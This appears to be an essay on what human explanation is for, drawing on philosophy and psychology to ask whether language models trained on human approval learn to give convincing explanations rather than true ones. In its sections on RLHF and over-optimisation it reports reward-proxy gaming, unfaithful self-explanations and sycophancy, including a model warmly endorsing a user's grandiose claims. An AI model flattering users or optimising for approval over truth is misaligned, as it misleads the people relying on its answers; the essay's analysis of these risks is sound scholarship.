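# The social functions of explanation, and whether AI trained on human approval explains to convince

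## What it means to ask what explanation is for

People explain things to understand and manage the world, but also to justify themselves and persuade others. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which of these purposes is more basic. The disagreement now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on human approval. People compare answers, and training makes the model produce more of what they liked. Such a model might learn to give true explanations, or it might learn to give convincing ones, meaning explanations that their audience accepts whether or not they are true.

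A single explanation can serve several purposes that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a car breaks down on the motorway a month after its service, and the owner asks the mechanic who serviced it why. "The timing belt snapped," says the mechanic. "They go without warning at this mileage, and the water pump is usually next." The owner can use this to predict trouble and to decide when to replace the next belt. But "without warning" also excuses the mechanic for not catching the problem during the service, and the remark about the pump helps sell another repair. Everything the mechanic said may be true, and a reader with only a transcript could not tell which of these purposes, if any, the mechanic had in mind.

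### Explanation, argument and justification

An explanation is an answer to a "why" or "how" question about something the asker already takes to be the case. Some philosophers include an audience in the definition. *Explanatory pragmatism*, a paper on medical AI, treats explanations as communicative acts in which an explainer conveys information so that an audience gains understanding. People also tend to use the word this way. In *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) found that people more readily call a speech act an explanation when it makes the listener understand. But people can also explain things alone. The essay *Explaining without language* describes someone who examines a puzzle box until they find that a tap on the top breaks a magnetic connection. They have an explanation before they put it into words for anyone. The opening definition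 covers this case and leaves open whether explaining is a social activity.

An argument is a set of reasons for accepting a claim that is in doubt. Arguments and explanations are often hard to tell apart by their wording, since both use "because", "thus" and "so". Govier, in *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, distinguishes them by what the speaker presumes about the audience. Someone who explains presumes the audience agrees that the thing is so, while someone who argues presumes the audience may disagree. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives an example of an argument that is not an explanation. If a doctor predicts that Susan will catch the measles, and doctors are nearly always right about this, that is a good argument that she will, but it doesn't explain why, because the prediction does not give her the measles.

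S. N. Thomas pointed out that the same statements, read the same way, can both show that something is so and say why. Govier grants this but still distinguishes arguments from explanations. Michel Dufour asked who gets to decide that a claim is settled enough to need only explaining. His worry has some force in the garage example. The owner agrees that the car died, so the mechanic's answer counts as an explanation, but she had no prior view about the belt. Robert Nozick, whom Govier quotes, noted that a successful explanation can lead people to believe the hypothesis it relies on. An explanation can therefore persuade without looking like an argument, as when the owner leaves believing what the mechanic said about the belt, though nobody has offered her any evidence for it.

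Justification means giving reasons that present one's own belief or act as acceptable to others. The phrase "without warning" is a justification within an explanation.

### Three senses of "function"

Asking what explanation is for means asking about its function, which can mean at least three things: what selection or a designer shaped a capacity to do, what motivates someone to use it, or what effects its use has. Biologists have long kept such questions apart. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, describes how the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual from its evolutionary history and adaptive significance.

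A trait's effects are a poor guide to why selection favoured it. Noses hold up spectacles, for example, but did not evolve to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists excluding such accidental uses among the standard aims of a theory of biological function. "Selected effects" theories define a trait's function as the past effect that explains why selection kept it. A rival approach, which goes back to Robert Cummins, ignores history and defines a part's function by what it contributes to the capacities of the whole system. Functions can also change over time, as with feathers, which may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, and later because they kept animals warm and helped them fly.

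The psychology of explanation has the same problem. Students who explain a text to themselves learn more than students who read it twice, and Lombrozo (2011) reviews much similar evidence in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*. But she concedes in a footnote that, on many accounts, these benefits count as the function of explanation only if natural selection or learning produced the mechanisms behind them, and the paper does not defend that claim. The effects of explaining are also not always good. Lombrozo's earlier review, *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), warns that explanations built on false beliefs can perpetuate the error.

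A person's motive for explaining can also differ from the function for which the capacity to explain was selected. Lombrozo argues that because the mind cannot measure how useful an explanation will turn out to be, it has to rely on imperfect cues such as simplicity and breadth. A person may therefore want only the satisfaction of a good explanation, even though the capacity exists because satisfying explanations tended to be useful. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares this satisfaction to orgasm, which rewards sex, whose evolutionary function is reproduction. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold the opposing view that human reasoning evolved mainly for justifying oneself and persuading others. Their theory is also compatible with reasoners who sincerely want only the truth, so a survey in which people say they explain out of curiosity would not refute it. An experiment in which good explainers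 win disputes would not confirm it either.

### Truth about the world and faithfulness to the source

An explanation can fail to be true or fail to be faithful, and the two failures call for different tests. An explanation is true if it correctly identifies what the thing explained depended on. An explanation of one's own answer or act is faithful if it correctly identifies what produced that answer or act. Strictly, faithfulness is just truth about oneself, but an explanation can easily be right about the subject of an answer and wrong about what produced the answer, or the reverse.

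People can give a good reason for an action without giving the reason they acted on, and they can report their actual reason accurately even when it rests on a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has an example of each. In the first, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but ministers voted for it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If they say they voted for it to reduce obesity, they are right about the tax's effect but misrepresent their decision. In the second, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has betrayed him. If he says so, he reports his motive correctly, though he is wrong about Desdemona.

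Now suppose the owner asks the mechanic, "How do you know it was the belt?" and the mechanic answers, "I saw it was frayed." If the mechanic never looked, and named the belt because it is the usual cause, the answer misreports where the diagnosis came from, even if the belt was frayed. Inspecting the engine would show whether the belt snapped, but not whether the mechanic had relied on seeing it. To test that, one would have to change what the mechanic claims to have relied on, for instance by presenting a car with the same symptoms but a sound belt, and see whether the diagnosis changes. The same is true of a language model that gives an answer and then explains how it got there. Even if the answer is correct and the explanation sensible, the model may have reached the answer another way.

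### How approval training works

Approval training is any training that rewards a model for outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the recipe that later work treats as standard. They started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text and so tended to continue a user's question instead of answering it.

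1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts the team fitted a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. This stage used no human labels.

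The usual formula for fitting a reward model gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With equal scores, each option has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect a score only by affecting what the raters chose.

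Approval and truth can rise together. After Ouyang and colleagues trained models on human approval, contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, the trained models invented material 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It probably helped that raters of summaries have the source text, which makes invented details checkable. A detail is checkable if the evaluator, meaning the person or model whose judgement supplies the reward, can test it against evidence with the time and knowledge available. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

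RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside a newer technique that rewards answers a program can verify, such as solutions to math problems. Preference training deals largely with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify, which presumably include much of what makes an explanation convincing.

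### Why a measure can stop tracking its goal

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Proxies tend to work until someone optimizes for them. Suppose the garage starts paying its mechanics by customer rating. At first, the easiest way to get a better rating may be to do a better repair. Once repairs are about as good as the mechanics can make them, mechanics who keep trying to raise their ratings will do so through reassuring talk. The general rule is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, and Lambert cites its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

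In machine learning, over-optimisation means that the proxy score keeps rising during training while the quality it stands for improves at first and then declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. Lambert reports a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, made a reward model from each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

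Developers usually apply a brake. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity being maximised is

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda D_{KL}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty limits how strongly training optimizes the score, but it doesn't make the score a better measure.

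Bai's experiment concerns the gap between a reward model and the preferences it imitates. Those preferences can also differ from the truth, and even a perfect reward model would not fix this, since it would predict what raters like, including their mistakes. Lambert notes that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to accuracy. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what its user appears to believe, even when that is false. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o warmly agreed with a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

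### What explaining could be for in a machine

The three senses of function carry over to language models, though not smoothly. Training resembles selection because it keeps changes to the model's parameters that improve the score and discards others. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls it a form of artificial selection and concludes that parts of a model can have functions in the same sense as parts of an animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more cautious about whether training is the relevant kind of selection process, but they treat RLHF as one possible source of functions that concern the world and not just text. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), they reason that tuning a model towards outputs labelled as true requires it to match how things are. A 2026 conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent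 the World?*, argues instead that such tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs. The two views predict nearly the same behaviour where labellers are reliable, so the cases that decide between them are those where the labeller is wrong. In those cases the reward follows the labeller, which seems to favour the 2026 paper.

Motive is harder to apply to machines. An explanatory drive is a motive to seek or produce explanations because doing so is itself rewarded. In people the reward is a feeling, but a training signal can serve as the reward in a machine without the machine feeling anything. In 1943, Norbert Wiener and his colleagues proposed that goal-directed behaviour in both animals and machines meant only "purpose controlled by feed-back" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A model would have an explanatory drive in this minimal sense if training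 had rewarded explaining itself, so that it kept explaining even when this made its answers no more accurate or useful.

RLHF does not obviously give a model a drive to explain. The score applies to the whole answer, so training rewards explaining only if raters prefer answers that contain explanations. After training ends, there are no more scores to reward the disposition. Any drive to explain that a model has therefore comes from raters' preferences, and it is an open question whether those preferences lead the model to favour convincing explanations over true ones.

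Whether AI trained on human approval explains to convince depends partly on what explanation does for people. Models learn first from human writing and then from human judgements, so if people explain mostly to get things right, both should push models towards truth. It also depends on how much audiences shape the explanations they receive. Listeners exercise epistemic vigilance, meaning they scrutinise speakers and what they say. This limits what speakers can gain from falsehood and gives those who expect scrutiny a reason to be accurate. Finally, it depends on whether training reproduces that effect. A car's owner will drive home after a repair and find out whether it holds, but a rater may spend only a few minutes on an answer and never learn what came of it. The rater could therefore reward a plausible falsehood even if the sole purpose of human explanation is understanding.

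## Theories on which explanation serves prediction and control

The idea that people explain things in order to predict and control them predates the experiments on it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik called the power to explain "a kind of distance-receptor in time". An explanation lets a person prepare for something before it happens, much as eyes let an animal react to something before it arrives. Fritz Heider, a social psychologist, gave an everyday example in 1958. If he found sand on his desk, he would want to know where it came from, because only then could he hope to do anything about it.

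Lombrozo quotes both men and contrasts them with philosophers who think explanations are valuable for their own sake. Carl Hempel supported both views. In 1948 he and a co-author said explanation matters because it helps people anticipate and control events, but in 1962 he named a separate motive for science, an "insatiable intellectual curiosity". Both views may be right, as Gopnik suggests by comparing explanation with orgasm, and the theory behind her comparison describes how.

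### A drive to find causes

Gopnik's theory grew out of the "theory theory" defended in Gopnik (1996), the view that a child's understanding of the world develops much as scientific theories change. Gopnik and Wellman later restated this view mathematically in *Reconstructing constructivism*. In their version, a child's theory is a map of what causes what, with probabilities attached, and the child uses the rules of probability to revise the map as evidence comes in.

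Gopnik argues that people have a mental system that builds such theories to uncover the causes of what they observe. It is easiest to see in children and scientists, but ordinary adults have it too. Finding causes often takes effort, because people have to do something and watch what happens. Scientists do this through experiments, and Gopnik thinks children do it through play. The system therefore comes with a motive, which Gopnik calls the "theory drive", to make sense of new evidence with existing theories and to change those theories when the evidence requires it. *Explanations as orgasms*, a Cognition and Culture blog post, reports Gopnik's names for the drive's two characteristic feelings: "hmm" for the curiosity that starts a search and "aha" for the pleasure that ends it.

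Gopnik uses the word "explanation" for the "aha" feeling itself, which she compares to orgasm, rather than for the answer that brings it on. People can enjoy a false explanation, just as contraception lets them enjoy sex without reproducing. Gopnik says that the link between the feeling and the system behind it is contingent, so the feeling can occur even when the system has not worked. One important difference is that someone who enjoys a false explanation, unlike a couple using contraception, does not know that they are getting the pleasure without the result.

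Gopnik published a longer version of the argument as a chapter in *Explanation and Cognition*, and a review of the book called the chapter "gonzo" and "a touch overinclusive". Cognition and Culture accepts that the feelings deserve study but doubts that children are little scientists, and adds that explaining can be unpleasant. It describes experiments from 2005 by Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley, who gave people a belief and asked them either to explain it or to say what it could explain. Those who explained the belief then valued it less, and religious participants did the same when the belief was that God exists. The experiments suggest that people may have reasons to leave some things unexplained, but they don't show that explaining felt bad, because participants didn't report their feelings.

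*Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes the "learning progress" hypothesis, that people find it rewarding to reduce their errors in prediction or control. A false explanation would be unlikely to produce that reward for long, because it would have to keep improving people's predictions. But people have to notice their progress to find it rewarding, and they can misjudge how much they have learned.

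### Explanation for export

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, propose that explanation serves to pick out information people can use to predict and intervene in new cases, a hypothesis they call "explanation for export". For example, a forest fire started by an unattended campfire also needed oxygen, but people explain the fire by mentioning the campfire. On their account, this is because oxygen is nearly always present, so mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict or prevent the next fire. Mentioning the campfire does help, because campfires are present only some of the time and fires are more likely when they are.

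Their evidence comes from teleological explanations, which explain a thing by what it is for. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that such an explanation works only if the thing is there because it has the effect cited, a view similar to selected-effects theories.

In the first experiment, 36 Harvard undergraduates read short stories about how something got its features. In one, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves and like the large ones because they echo. Some participants read that Sally enlarged the caves to improve the echo. Others read that she enlarged them because she noticed that large caves were popular, without knowing why they were. In a third version, she enlarged them by accident. The question was why Sally's caves are large, and one possible answer was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." Across all the stories, 86% accepted the answer about function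 when the owner or maker had intended that function, 50% when popularity alone had guided the change, and 17% when the change was accidental. Acceptance did not differ significantly between stories about natural objects, animals and manufactured objects.

The 50% is odd, because the echo is a cause of the enlargement in the popularity story. Some readers may have missed this, so Lombrozo and Carey asked another 32 students whether the change would have happened without the feature's useful effect. The students correctly said that it probably wouldn't have in 81% of cases, but they accepted the explanation in only 53%.

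People accepted explanations that cite a function even when no one had intended the function. When natural selection had produced the feature, 94% accepted that lemurs have large eyes "because large eyes are better for catching bugs", and similar explanations, compared with 78% when scientists had bred the animals for it. The difference was not significant. Evidence of a pattern did raise acceptance. In the fourth experiment, people read about an inventor who copied whatever features sold well, without knowing why they sold. The answer about function was accepted by 58% of those who read one such story and 81% of those who had read two similar stories first. Repeating the accident stories had no such effect.

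Lombrozo and Carey conclude that people want an explanation to name a real cause, which helps with intervention, and to fit a general pattern, which helps with prediction. Their experiments are better evidence of what people accept than of why they accept it. Lombrozo and Carey had not expected patterns to matter and formed their hypothesis from that finding, so the same results could not independently test it. Participants also never had to predict or control anything. A familiar pattern might make an explanation easier to believe, which would be just as useful for persuading people. In the pattern experiment, repetition also raised acceptance of the plain mechanical answer, that the inventor had made the thing that way, from 75% to 97%.

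Everyday explanations also look less exportable than the hypothesis suggests. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, point out that people often answer why-questions with stories full of concrete detail. For example, someone explaining why she moved to Leeds may describe a particular job, flat and row with a landlord, and much of this won't apply to anyone else.

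### Picky with a purpose

Lombrozo and her colleague Emily Liquin have since proposed a broader hypothesis, "picky with a purpose". They suggest that explaining things often helps people learn partly because people are very selective about what they want explained and which explanations they accept. A baker wonders why the piecrust is soggy, but not why the clock showed 1:37 when she noticed. She also wouldn't accept the Big Bang as an explanation for the soggy crust, even though the pie wouldn't exist without it. A stronger version of the hypothesis adds that people are selective because it helps them learn.

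Lombrozo and Liquin count learning as useful only if it is about how or why something happened and helps with other cases or with the person's goals. Their account could easily become circular if "useful learning" just meant whatever people like to have explained. They predict that people will be more curious about a why-question when the answer is likely to teach them something useful, and more satisfied with an explanation that does so.

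Liquin and Lombrozo (2020), in *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood*, define explanation-seeking curiosity as a drive state that motivates learning how or why something is the case. In children, its triggers include surprise and the usefulness of the information. Infants prefer to explore objects that have violated their expectations, and preschoolers play longer with a toy after seeing an adult look surprised by it. In one task, four- and five-year-olds favoured unknown rewards over known ones only when what they found out could guide a later choice.

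With adults, the two researchers used real questions from internet forums, such as why food turns black when it burns. People were most curious about the questions whose answers they expected to be informative and useful. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same people made all the ratings and someone who is already curious may expect more from the answer. A later study used a task in which a mathematical model could calculate how much people were likely to learn from an answer. People were more curious when they were likely to learn more, by the model's calculation. This is better evidence that curiosity follows real opportunities to learn.

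Satisfaction is a weaker guide to how much people learn from an explanation. People say they are most satisfied with explanations they think taught them something useful, but this impression is easy to manipulate. In one study, participants took a fake test that supposedly showed which explanations they would learn most from. The labels rating how much they would learn were random, but participants thought they had learned more from explanations labelled "high" and found them more satisfying. Judging an explanation satisfying also made people think they had learned more from it. Satisfaction only modestly and inconsistently predicted scores on the multiple-choice questions or recall task used to measure learning.

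Lombrozo and Liquin reply that the impression of learning may be reliable enough to be useful on the whole, or that the benefit may come from dissatisfaction, which keeps people looking until they find a better explanation. Children do tend to repeat a question when the answer explains nothing. But the long-run benefit to learning still needs testing, and dissatisfaction can't help when people are satisfied with a false explanation.

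### The feeling of understanding

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues that people treat the sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is right, though much of that sense comes from two ordinary biases.

One bias is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people answered questions about common causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong in at least a tenth of cases. The other bias is hindsight. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. When they were asked to recall their estimates three to six months after the trips, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as more accurate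 than they had been. People who explain an event already know how it turned out, so they are prone to feel that it had to happen.

Nobody in either study explained anything. Trout extends the results to explanation because why-questions seem no different, which is plausible but an extra step. Experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices are more directly relevant, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists overrate their understanding too.

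Trout's better examples come from the history of science. Galen blamed melancholy on black bile and presumably felt that he understood it, and alchemists presumably felt the same way about their own theories. Trout grants that Darwin also found natural selection a satisfying explanation, and was right. But if the feeling of understanding is reliable only when the theory behind it is good, its reliability comes from the theory. The danger is that people stop looking once they have the feeling. How often they do is unclear. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), a paper on artificial curiosity, found very little research confirming that curiosity ends once people have satisfied it.

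The philosopher Henk de Regt replied in *Making Sense of Understanding* that understanding does matter to knowledge if one thinks of understanding pragmatically. Trout answered in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had misread his proposal. Trout's original paper criticized the feeling of understanding, and one can distrust that feeling while still valuing the ability to use a theory.

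Gopnik's theory allows the feeling of understanding to be mistaken, so none of this refutes it. The question is how often the feeling can be mistaken before the drive for explanation stops being worth having. Trout thinks people have had more false experiences of understanding than genuine ones. But many of the examples concern the heavens or the hidden causes of disease, where mistakes were hard to detect. The feeling may be much more reliable when people are explaining doors, fires and one another.

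### What corrects a false explanation

People can discover that an explanation is wrong when predictions or repairs based on it fail. They can't discover this from the feeling of understanding alone. Suppose the car owner believes the mechanic and starts replacing her timing belt early. If her car keeps breaking down on the motorway, she has a reason to doubt that the belt was the problem. The mechanic has many more chances to find out, because he sees hundreds of cars.

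Results only help if people can interpret them. Liquin and Lombrozo report that in complicated tasks, children aged three to six who see evidence against their expectations don't then try the actions that would distinguish the possible causes. They tend to look for results that fit the idea they already have. Adults have a related problem, since they rarely see what would have happened if they had acted differently. Trout quotes the alchemist Paracelsus, who claimed to have found a universal medicine and listed diseases he said it had cured, including leprosy and cancer. Some patients recover without treatment, and he had no way of knowing which of his would have. Employers never find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed, which may be one reason they still trust unstructured interviews, even though studies show that these interviews make their predictions worse. Trout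 mentions one experiment in which a strict programme of feedback eliminated overconfidence, but adds that people get no comparable feedback from ordinary explaining.

Prediction may be the only way to check an explanation of remote things, and it is not always enough. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe, to predict the positions of the planets for more than a thousand years. Its predictions were useful, although its account of why the planets appear to move as they do was wrong. Control is usually a stricter test, because someone who changes the supposed cause and sees no effect can discover an error that they could miss if they only checked predictions. Astronomers could not test Ptolemy's system this way because they could not move the Earth.

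One-off events allow even less correction. Trout borrows an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which investigators study the cockpit transcripts after a plane crash and find a tired crew, bad weather and a misunderstanding over the radio. All of these are common on flights that land safely, so knowing about them does little to predict the next crash, and nobody can repeat the flight with a rested crew. According to a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, hindsight leads people to fix on a single causal story and neglect other reasonable ones. The review also lists the need to avoid blame, a motive unrelated to prediction, as a source of hindsight bias.

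People care a great deal about explaining such events, although explanation for export seems to imply that they should care less, since little carries over to new cases. Gopnik's theory can account for this, because a drive that responds to the feeling of having found a cause will respond whether or not the cause will ever matter again. Investigators can also compare many crashes and find patterns that no single crash reveals, but most people who want a disaster explained are not doing that.

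### Why people explain aloud

The view that explaining helps people predict and control their own surroundings raises the question of why much of it takes place in conversation, when they could do it silently. The usual answer is that people also get explanations from others and then use them. As Liquin and Lombrozo point out, a child cannot experiment on germs or the moon, and may have to ask. By the age of six, children tend to explore what they can observe directly and ask questions about what they can't. Adults depend on others too. Trout suggests that the understanding a good explanation conveys is often the achievement of a community, since even scientists mostly defer to experts and textbooks beyond their own speciality.

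Relying on others saves effort, but it can also leave errors uncorrected. Preschoolers don't test a surprising claim if it comes from a source they have found reliable, although older children do. Cognition and Culture speculates that the discomfort people feel at some explanations is a defence against being talked into things. Some such defence would be useful if explanations come largely from other people, because listeners can't tell from the feeling of understanding whether a speaker is right or merely fluent.

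Another problem with the reply is that it explains why the owner asks about her car, but not why the mechanic answers, or why the answer includes the words "without warning", which don't improve the mechanic's own predictions. The mechanic may answer because customers pay for it, out of kindness, or to protect the garage's reputation. Kindness is a reason to get the explanation right. Payment and reputation may be too, if the owner is likely to discover a mistake, but they also give the mechanic a reason to care whether she accepts the explanation.

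## Theories on which explanation serves justification, persuasion and communication

The mechanic wants the car's owner to accept his explanation, but she has reason to be careful. Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) builds a theory of human reasoning on this problem. The theory is about reasons and arguments, so applying it to explanations requires some extra assumptions.

### Why speakers need arguments

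Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean producing or judging an argument that is at least partly explicit, with a conclusion and some reasons to accept it. People reach most of their conclusions without being aware of any reasons for them, as when they recognise a face, and Mercier and Sperber call this intuitive inference. They use "function" in the selected-effects sense, in which a trait can have several functions. Human feet allow both running and walking, but their shape suits walking better, which suggests that walking is their main function. Similarly, they claim that arguing is the main function of reasoning, but allow that it may have others.

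They start from the fact that communication lasts only if both sides benefit. If listeners usually lost by listening, they would stop, and nobody would have a reason to speak. But speakers can often gain by misleading people. Some signals are proof of their own honesty. A deer with large antlers must be strong enough to grow them, and anyone who says "I am not mute" is telling the truth. Most of what people tell each other comes without such proof, so listeners need epistemic vigilance. They adjust their trust to how competent and well-meaning the speaker seems, and they check what they hear against what they already believe.

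This protection also leads listeners to reject true and useful information from people they don't trust enough. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he only tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. A speaker can show that rejecting the conclusion fits badly with things the listener already believes or will take on trust. The listener then gains information she would otherwise have rejected, and the speaker gets the message across. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved because it brought these benefits to both.

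This theory doesn't require speakers to be honest. In a reply to commentators published with the 2011 paper, Mercier and Sperber write that people argue "for whatever it is advantageous to them to have their audience believe". They expect something like an arms race, in which listeners get better at spotting bad arguments and speakers get better at making arguments that listeners accept.

### Biased speakers and exacting listeners

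The theory predicts myside bias, the tendency to find reasons for what one already believes and overlook reasons against it, because reasons against a speaker's own view rarely help to convince someone else. It also predicts that speakers will be lazy, waiting for objections instead of preparing for them. Suppose Sarah and Martin are choosing a flat, and Martin says his commute would be shorter from the one in Brooklyn. Sarah objects that hers would be longer, and Martin replies that she only goes to work twice a week. He could have prepared for this objection, but she might have raised any of a dozen others, so it was less work to wait for hers.

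The predictions for listeners are nearly the opposite. Listeners should be demanding, because accepting a bad argument can hurt them, and fairly objective, because rejecting a good one can hurt them too. The same person may therefore judge other people's reasons well but their own poorly.

Mercier and Sperber argue that speakers want to persuade and listeners want to be informed, and that arguing would have been no use to listeners who couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Readers often miss the listener's half of the theory and conclude that reasoning is only for winning, which Mercier and Sperber call the misunderstanding they are "most eager to correct".

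The pressure towards truth, then, comes mostly from the listener, and it should be weak when the listener already agrees, doesn't care or can't check. The car's owner can ask to see the snapped belt, but she can't easily check whether such belts snap "without warning". Someone rating a language model's answer puts even less pressure on the explainer, because the rater loses nothing by being wrong.

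In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) say the theory would be undermined by evidence that people are deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views. Mercier and Sperber admit that many researchers already believe this. Evidence that myside bias runs through all of human thinking would also count against the theory, because the bias's presence in reasoning would then no longer suggest that reasoning is for arguing.

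### Reasons as self-justification

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber added a second function, justifying oneself to others. People who live and work together need to know what to expect of one another. Giving reasons for what they did lets them present their conduct as acceptable, protect their reputations and indicate which standards they accept. In *Reasoning and Argumentation* (2025), Mercier calls the resulting view the "interactionist theory of reason".

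The mechanic might say he left the old belt in place because it looked fine. According to the book, people choose such reasons "less for their psychological accuracy" than for how well they justify, and the causal role people give their reasons is "largely fictitious". The mechanic may have left the belt because he was in a hurry, and he may not know that this was why. If the book is right, people's explanations of their own acts are usually unfaithful, even when nobody intends to deceive.

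### From reasons to explanations

Mercier and Sperber distinguish explanations from justifications. Someone who accounts for an answer in an experiment by saying "I'm too tired to think" explains the answer without giving any reason to think it is right. They limit their theory to reason as they define it, leaving out other kinds of inference, which people presumably rely on heavily when figuring out why a car has stopped.

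*The Enigma of Reason* proposes that when people use reasons to explain what they did, the explanation serves to justify it.

A theory of this kind needs another premise to cover explanations of the world. One candidate is that these explanations can serve as arguments, as the mechanic's account of the belt did. Some evidence suggests that people use them this way. In early studies of argument, participants asked to defend their views on questions such as what causes school failure tended to offer plausible causal stories instead of data. Mercier and Sperber reply that people preferred evidence in later studies that gave them access to it. But if speakers fall back on plausible explanations when they lack evidence, listeners will hear the most persuasive explanations when they have the least to check them against.

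Mercier's 2016 review also lists explanation among the abilities that researchers increasingly think have social functions. This is weak support for the theory, because the review is reporting a trend among researchers, and the function it mentions, efficient communication, need not involve persuading anyone. The theory applies best to explanations of oneself and to explanations offered to someone who might doubt them, and much less to a person wondering alone why a tap drips.

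### Does it pay to spread one's own beliefs?

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci says he thinks the theory has a gap even as an account of arguments. He grants that speakers can gain by making others believe whatever would be useful to the speaker. But myside bias leads people to defend what they already believe, and spreading those beliefs may not help them. If I convince you of my views about where to find food, you may help me gather it, or you may get there first. Dogramaci sees no general reason to expect the speaker to benefit.

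He supports this by considering what evidence each side might have. Suppose two people disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow.

- If they have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misread it, so on average nobody gains when the speaker wins.
- If the speaker has better evidence and knows it, she can simply share it, and being biased doesn't help.
- If she has better evidence without knowing it, arguing might bring it out. But the same habit would make her argue just as hard when her evidence was worse.

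Mercier's own examples do little to resolve this. When Martin tells Sarah that line A wasn't working, he gives her evidence she lacked, as Dogramaci recommends. When he argues for the Brooklyn flat, a one-sided case may well help him, but he is defending a preference more than a belief.

*The Enigma of Reason* gives a better answer, that bias can divide up the work. Two engineers, Ella and Dick, have to choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. Each could research the pros and cons of both designs. Or Ella could argue for the suspension bridge and Dick for the cantilever, and they could then judge each other's arguments. If judging arguments is easier than finding them, the second method gives them the same review with about half the research. After reading a draft of Dogramaci's paper, Mercier made the related suggestion that people do best to start by assuming they are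 right and let their listeners sort the true beliefs from the false.

Dogramaci accepts that dividing the work might help with bridges or mathematical proofs, but argues that in ordinary life the reasons on each side are seldom hard to find, and that people who miss them usually do so because of myside bias. This seems right about many everyday choices, but less so about explanations. A car can fail to start for dozens of reasons, and two mechanics who each pursue their own hunch may cover more of them than two who both try to be even-handed. But the benefit depends on having someone on the other side. Ella has Dick, who also wants a good bridge, while a car owner listening to her mechanic usually has nobody looking for the reasons he left out.

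Mercier and Sperber's replies to critics predate Dogramaci's paper but bear on it. If people argue for whatever it suits them to have others believe, as they argue in their 2011 reply, it is clear how speakers benefit. But the bias should then favour convenient claims over sincerely held ones, and the theory has to explain why people also defend beliefs that bring them no advantage. Perhaps people usually need others to go along with plans based on their own beliefs. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs need to agree on how to turn it, even if neither has found the best way. Mercier and Sperber mention coordination mainly as a case in which both sides want the truth, so this explanation would add to their theory.

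Dogramaci also asks why evolution would have left people so bad at reasoning alone, when unbiased solitary reasoning would surely have helped a hunter-gatherer. The 2011 reply accepts that reasoning may have helped individuals too, but notes that people make most decisions by intuition, without reasoning in the narrow sense. A hunter could follow tracks well without constructing arguments about them. This makes poor solitary reasoning less surprising, though it doesn't show that better reasoning would have been useless.

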